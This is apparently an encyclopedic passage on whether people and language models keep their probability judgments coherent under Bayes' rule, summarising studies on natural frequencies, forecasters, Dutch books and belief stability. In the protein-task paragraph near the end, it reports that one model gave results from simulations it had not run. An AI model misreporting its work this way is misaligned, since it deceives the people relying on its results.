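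The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people follow Bayes' rule more often when such problems use counts, which they called natural frequencies, instead of percentages. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without cancer, so 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Across 15 problems, the share of answers that followed Bayes' rule rose from 16% to 46%. In a 1998 study of 48 physicians, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found a similar rise, from 10% to 46%.

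Natural frequencies help because the counts of 8 and 95 already reflect the base rate, so the reader only has to add and divide. With counts that leave out the base rate, such as 792 of every 1,000 women with cancer and 96 of every 1,000 without, the reader still has to multiply.

Natural frequencies help, but most people still answer incorrectly. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 studies and found that, on average, about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. This improvement weakens one use of the argument from inability, because although nobody can make all their credences coherent, many people who get a single triplet wrong could get it right if they saw the numbers in a different format.

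### When people supply all three numbers

In the studies above, people supplied only the posterior, but in a 2019 study Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji also asked for the prior and the likelihoods. Participants read that a man and a woman work at the same hospital and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that the man (or, for other participants, the woman) had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what percentages of male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could compute a posterior from each person's own numbers.

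Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, reanalysed the answers of 294 of these people and found that the stated posteriors were close to the computed ones. The order of the questions had some effect, with a difference of 0.33 between people who gave the likelihoods first and people who gave them last, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete separation).

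This was a fairer test of coherence than the cab problem, because the participants could not disagree with numbers they had chosen themselves. But it was an easy test, because almost everyone knows that surgeons are doctors, so the evidence nearly settles the question whatever the prior.

Participants in the 2019 research also judged another person who had drawn the same kind of conclusion, that a man was more likely than a woman to be the surgeon. Many called that person unintelligent or immoral, and often sexist. People can therefore follow Bayes' rule yet condemn someone else for doing the same. This makes ordinary disapproval a poor guide to which credences are irrational, which matters for arguments that appeal to what people intuitively find unreasonable.

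### What incoherence costs

If incoherence exposes people to losses, those losses might show up in their lives. In "How Bad Is Incoherence?" (2016), Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig found little evidence that people whose preferences or probabilities violate coherence are poorer, less healthy or less happy. This is weak evidence that incoherence is harmless, because most researchers who record such violations never measure what happens to the people afterwards. It is evidence against the idea that bookmakers like those in the Dutch book argument are common, but the argument doesn't require them to be common if the sure loss is treated as a sign of conflicting valuations.

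In "Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians" (2016), Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gigerenzer tested triplets directly. They asked economists about the PSA test for prostate cancer and checked whether each person's answers fitted Bayes' rule. Those whose answers did were no more accurate than the rest. An economist can be coherent and still start from the wrong rate, like the colleague who thinks that four in five patients are sick.

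By contrast, studies of forecasters have linked coherence with accuracy. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2017 that "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in a forecasting tournament, did at least as well as less accurate forecasters and students on laboratory tests of coherence. In a 2013 study, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked forecasters for several logically related probabilities, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. The resulting group forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average.

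Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tried something similar with intelligence analysts in 2018. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 1 and then averaging across analysts cut the mean error by 61%. Training in a technique that intelligence agencies recommend did not improve accuracy.

The theorem behind the accuracy argument guarantees part of such gains, so the data can only show the size of that part. Averaging across people also helps, for reasons unrelated to coherence. No theorem guarantees the finding that coherent forecasters deserve more weight, because a forecaster could be coherent but badly informed.

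The economists' and forecasters' findings are compatible, because a check for coherence catches only some errors. It is useful if most errors come from careless arithmetic or inconsistent attention, but it misses those that come from bad information. The forecasting studies also show only a correlation. Careful people may be both more coherent and better informed, in which case making a careless person more coherent would bring only the guaranteed part of the gain.

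### Language models asked in separate conversations

A language model, which writes text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless developers add a memory. Researchers can therefore ask for a prior, a likelihood and a posterior in separate conversations, so that the model cannot adjust one number to fit the others. Psychologists cannot do this with people, who remember their earlier answers.

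Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used this method on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one case, they calculated prior odds from how probable a model made "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as endings to "My favourite author is". They calculated posterior odds by measuring both probabilities again after a sentence about preferring social observers, and the likelihood ratio from how probable that sentence was after each author's name.

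The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the log likelihood ratio and the change in log odds, measured over 6,460 comparisons. It ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. An earlier comparison by Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

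The correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every update were half the right size, so a high correlation does not mean that a model follows Bayes' rule. The slope of the same data, which corresponds to Grether's β with α fixed at 1, is more informative. In Imran and colleagues' main results, the models' slopes lay between 0.30 and 0.48, so a likelihood ratio of 3:1 multiplied the odds by about 1.7 at most. They could not say why every model moved too little, but they suspect a link with how improbable the evidence sentences were.

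They also doubt whether these numbers are credences, because the probability that a model will write "Jane Austen" depends on how people phrase things as well as on anything like an opinion about the speaker's favourite author. The models were small and had not been trained as assistants, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models by asking for probabilities in words. He checked the law of total probability, which in the clinic requires the credence in a black strip to be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Each item gave a model some records, such as the past reliability of a news source, and asked in separate calls for the direct probability and for the parts of the sum. He measured the gap between the direct probability and the sum in log odds. If someone in the clinic said 0.50 for a black strip, the gap would be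 0.32.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A model's answers can change with the wording of a question, and that alone produces gaps. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to estimate the persistent gap, which is what remains after removing this noise. The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large gaps can push it above the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek. For Claude Opus, Grok and GLM, the data are consistent with no persistent gap. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but averaging repeated answers would remove most of GLM's and leave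 most of Gemini's.

The posteriors given by the two most coherent models differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from those implied by their own priors and likelihood ratios. Almost all the gaps were near zero on items that stated every probability and required only a calculation. The gaps were larger when a model had to turn verbal evidence into numbers, particularly for claims made up of several linked parts.

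In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. As with human forecasters, a large gap is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which number to change. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answer was usually further from the truth than the sum, but for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek the sum was worse.

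Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, compared two ways of choosing a label in Jev and Laya, two systems built for classification. Each system could choose a label directly, or estimate probabilities for broad categories and combine them with probabilities for the labels inside each category. The two methods disagreed substantially in both systems. On a set of customer requests, the second method lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

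### One conversation or several

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching one rating threshold and the same film reaching a lower one. They then looked for three kinds of Dutch book, which arise when a model gives exhaustive alternatives probabilities that do not add up to 1, makes an event less probable than another event that implies it, or gives different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event.

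With a separate conversation for each probability, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, a Dutch book was possible in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model, also improved markedly.

Which result matters depends on whether separate conversations with a model count as one thinker. Each conversation starts from the same trained model and the same information, unlike two clinicians with different evidence, who can hold different credences and jointly lose money on bets although neither is irrational. A customer who could place bets in several conversations could also collect the money from whoever runs the model. Within a single conversation, a model that can see its earlier answers can calculate a number that fits them, which shows that it can apply the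 rule, not that its separate judgments agree. People who give three numbers in one sitting can do the same.

The models' answers to the hospital questions depended on what was already in the conversation. Vitali and Banaji put the questions to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 420 times each. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%. By Bayes' rule, the person who operated must then be the doctor. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it gave the likelihoods first, but its median posterior was 95% when it gave them last, which does not fit the 0% it gave afterwards. In log odds this mismatch is infinite, but a bookmaker could win less than 5 cents from it on a $1 ticket. The models also judged people who reasoned as they did more harshly than humans had.

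Filbry and colleagues then tested posteriors in a game of Twenty Questions about animals. They used a model's own likelihoods and equal priors to compute what its credences should be after each answer. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. With reasoning off, all five models strayed far from the computed posteriors within a few questions. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

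The models' updating errors also affected how well they could identify an animal by asking questions. Each model chose its questions using its current credences, and a comparison program chose questions after updating by Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, every model ended with a probability for the right animal more than 30 percentage points below the program's. The program took its likelihoods from the model, so the main difference was the updating. This is more direct evidence of harm from such errors than the studies of people provide, although the game rewards good updating at every step.

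In a second task, about invented proteins, the researchers supplied the priors and the exact distributions. Models with reasoning calculated the posteriors almost exactly, making only arithmetic errors. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it came close to the correct posteriors. So a thinker that fails to follow the rule unaided may follow it with a calculator, which suggests that a requirement of coherence could apply to the tools people choose as well as to their unaided judgment.

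A model's stated probability may still not guide its behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs with their decisions and treats coherence as a separate question, because a decision maker can act sincerely on beliefs that break the probability laws. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the internal activity of 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, instead of their stated answers. They trained a classifier to infer from this activity how strongly each model treats a sentence as true, false or neither. To estimate a conditional credence, they applied the classifier to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

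The estimates were rarely exactly coherent but usually close. The median adjustment needed to make them coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the subject. The test is lenient, however. It uses credences in P, in x, and in P given x, but not in x given P, so it never checks a full triplet of prior, likelihood ratio and posterior.

Dies and colleagues also measured the stability of each belief, defined as the share of the model's other accepted or undecided claims that, when supposed true, leave the belief above a threshold. Across the 12 models, median stability was 0.88 for claims about where cities are and 0.71 for claims about what drugs treat. Among beliefs that a model held equally strongly, the less stable ones changed more when challenged in conversation in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. Conditional credences estimated before a conversation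 therefore carry some information about how a model will respond during it, as a person's conditional credences are supposed to. The result does not show that the models changed their credences by the right amount, because a challenge from a user who offers no evidence should change a credence very little.
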